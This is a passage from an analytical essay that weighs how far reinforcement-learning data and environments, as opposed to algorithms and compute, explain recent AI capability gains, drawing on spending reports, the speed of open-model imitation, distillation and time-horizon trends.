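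However, these shares depend on the order in which Ord added the two changes. He started with RL at the old answer length, then lengthened the trained model's answers. The reverse order would start by letting the older model write 30 times as much, and he had no data on that. If the older model gained nothing from the extra length, perhaps because it repeated itself, RL would add 34 points on MATH when it came second, compared with 6 when it came first. Its Shapley value, the average of the two, would be 20 of the 34 points, or 59%, instead of the 18% implied by Ord's table.

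Ord says that RL taught the model to make good use of long reasoning. His figures therefore show how much of the gain would disappear if the trained model had to answer briefly, but they don't show that the model could have made most of the gain without RL. Both his split and Ho and Berg's treat RL training as a single factor, so neither separates the effect of the RL problems from that of the RL algorithm.

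### What developers spend

Spending looks like a more direct measure of how much data matters. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for an Epoch AI newsletter in January 2026. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee put the price of a good copy of a product like Slack at about $300,000.

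Newer figures are larger but cover more than RL environments. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, reported that Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from foundation model developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. It gives no separate figure for RL environments.

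Whether this is a lot depends on the comparison. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion with OpenAI's projected $19 billion of research and development compute in 2026, and conclude that spending on compute is far larger than spending on environments. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at post-training. Final training runs take only a minority of research compute at the companies Epoch AI examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, so the ratio of data spending to compute spending can change a great deal depending on whether experiments are counted.

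Even an exact cost ratio wouldn't show how much of a capability gain the data caused, because the same task can have very different prices. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive licence. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate of about $2,400 in compute for training on one task. A task that costs $500 under a non-exclusive licence would make up 17% of the combined cost of task and compute. At four times the price, it would make up 45%, although the model would learn the same thing from it.

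Comparing purchases would undervalue algorithms. GRPO, for example, would count as zero because anyone can use it without paying DeepSeek. A sensible buyer also keeps buying tasks until the next one is barely worth its price. The price therefore reflects what the last task was expected to add, though the first thousand may have been worth far more.

Some of the money also buys very little. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese trade in training data, describes a 5-million-yuan order that subcontractors passed down until the price was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. The first 5% of the items had careful labels and the rest were padding. Large buyers now run ablations on each vendor's data and permanently drop vendors whose data don't help. These private ablations would be much better evidence than the invoices, because they measure what a dataset adds to a particular model.

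Spending on data is also hard to separate from spending on compute. Lawfare reports that Mercor spends more on tokens from AI models than on its employees, because vendors use models to generate data and judge other models' attempts. An AI laboratory would record its payment to Mercor as a data cost, although part of it pays for compute.

### The speed of imitation

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that data is the main driver of AI progress. His evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that competitors can copy data by training on a model's answers but can't extract its training tricks, settings or small architectural improvements that way, so catching up would be harder if those were behind most of the progress.

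This is reasonable evidence against a large role for secret training details, but much weaker evidence against a large role for algorithms in general, because the biggest algorithmic changes haven't stayed secret. DeepSeek published GRPO and its recipe for R1, and the DAPO team then matched DeepSeek's AIME score with problems of its own. That was a small run tested on one exam, but it shows a rival can catch up by copying the method without the data.

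We would expect fast imitation whether progress came from data that leak through a model's answers or from published algorithms, so we can't distinguish between these explanations by speed alone.

Training a model on another model's answers also passes on the effects of the other model's RL, as happened when Olmo 3 learned from its teachers' solutions. Ho and Berg mention that DeepSeek-V3 had learned partly from an earlier version of R1, so anyone who treats V3 as the model "before RL" is starting from a model that already has some of RL's effects.

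Distillation also makes followers look efficient, because analysts usually count only the student's compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an older model's performance with about 3% of the older model's training compute. MIRI estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell about 60-fold a year, while the 2024 study estimated nearly threefold. Copying may explain part of the difference.

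Competitors can also buy data instead of copying it. Chinese laboratories reportedly spend $500 million a year on it, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes Mercor's plan to open an Asian office and seek more customers among Chinese developers. This supports Patel's view that data matter and spread easily. But it also suggests that training on a rival's answers doesn't supply everything a laboratory needs, since laboratories would otherwise have little reason to pay so much for human-made data.

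The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026, open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A better test of Patel's argument would compare how quickly followers catch up on two kinds of skill. The first kind has public training methods but example answers that are hard to obtain, while the second has unpublished methods but example answers that are easy to obtain. If data drive the gains, followers should catch up faster on the second kind.

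Patel's conclusion also depends on defining data broadly, since he describes RL as a way to produce synthetic data. If rollouts count as data, RLVR is a data improvement by definition, and the speed of imitation is no further evidence for his conclusion.

### Trends and the effect of better environments

Some people have tried to infer the effect of RL data from the overall pace of progress. A common argument in 2025 was that developers had so far scaled up RL with poor environments, and that capabilities would jump once they had good ones. Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so he expected further improvements to help sustain the existing trend, not push progress above it.

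More generally, he argues that a steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which can seem like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and that progress would have slowed without them. A steady trend therefore doesn't show whether environments contributed a great deal or very little. Forethought makes a similar point about 2025, when a shortage of good internet text held progress back but new techniques such as RL kept the overall pace up.

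Greenblatt acknowledged that he could be wrong if developers had only just begun to improve their environments, or if AI systems soon became able to build good ones themselves. He doubted that either would cause a sudden change, because companies would be moving effort to environments from other work that was nearly as useful, and AI help with building them would increase gradually.

Progress in 2026 was faster than he expected, at least in software. In April he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He now expected AI systems to succeed half the time, by the end of 2026, on some software tasks that would take a person years, if the results were easy and cheap to check.

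*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes another forecaster's similar experience. In early 2026, the best measured model succeeded half the time on software tasks of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecaster guessed 24. A month later, the forecaster thought 24 was too low.

How far 2026 departed from the trend depends on where the trend starts. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that its index of model capabilities rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. *METR Time Horizons* gives two trends for the length of tasks that models can complete, one doubling every seven months and the other, for 2024 and 2025, every 3.5 months. Starting from five hours, the slower trend reaches about 16 hours after a year and the faster one about 54. A result of 40 hours would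 therefore be well above the slower trend but below the faster one.

The acceleration began at roughly the time that developers turned to reasoning models and RL, and the later gains were especially large on tasks that a program can check. Both facts are consistent with RLVR and its environments together making a large difference. They don't show how much each contributed, because developers adopted the method and bought the environments over the same period.

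Greenblatt's forecast was therefore too low for these software tasks, but the people who expected a jump from better environments weren't necessarily right about the cause, because compute, base models and the software around the models were changing too. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggested that models do well on the longest tasks mainly because they are easy to split up and delegate, with RL on similar tasks playing a smaller part. If so, performance should be much less impressive on equally long tasks that are hard to divide among many workers who each know little about the whole.
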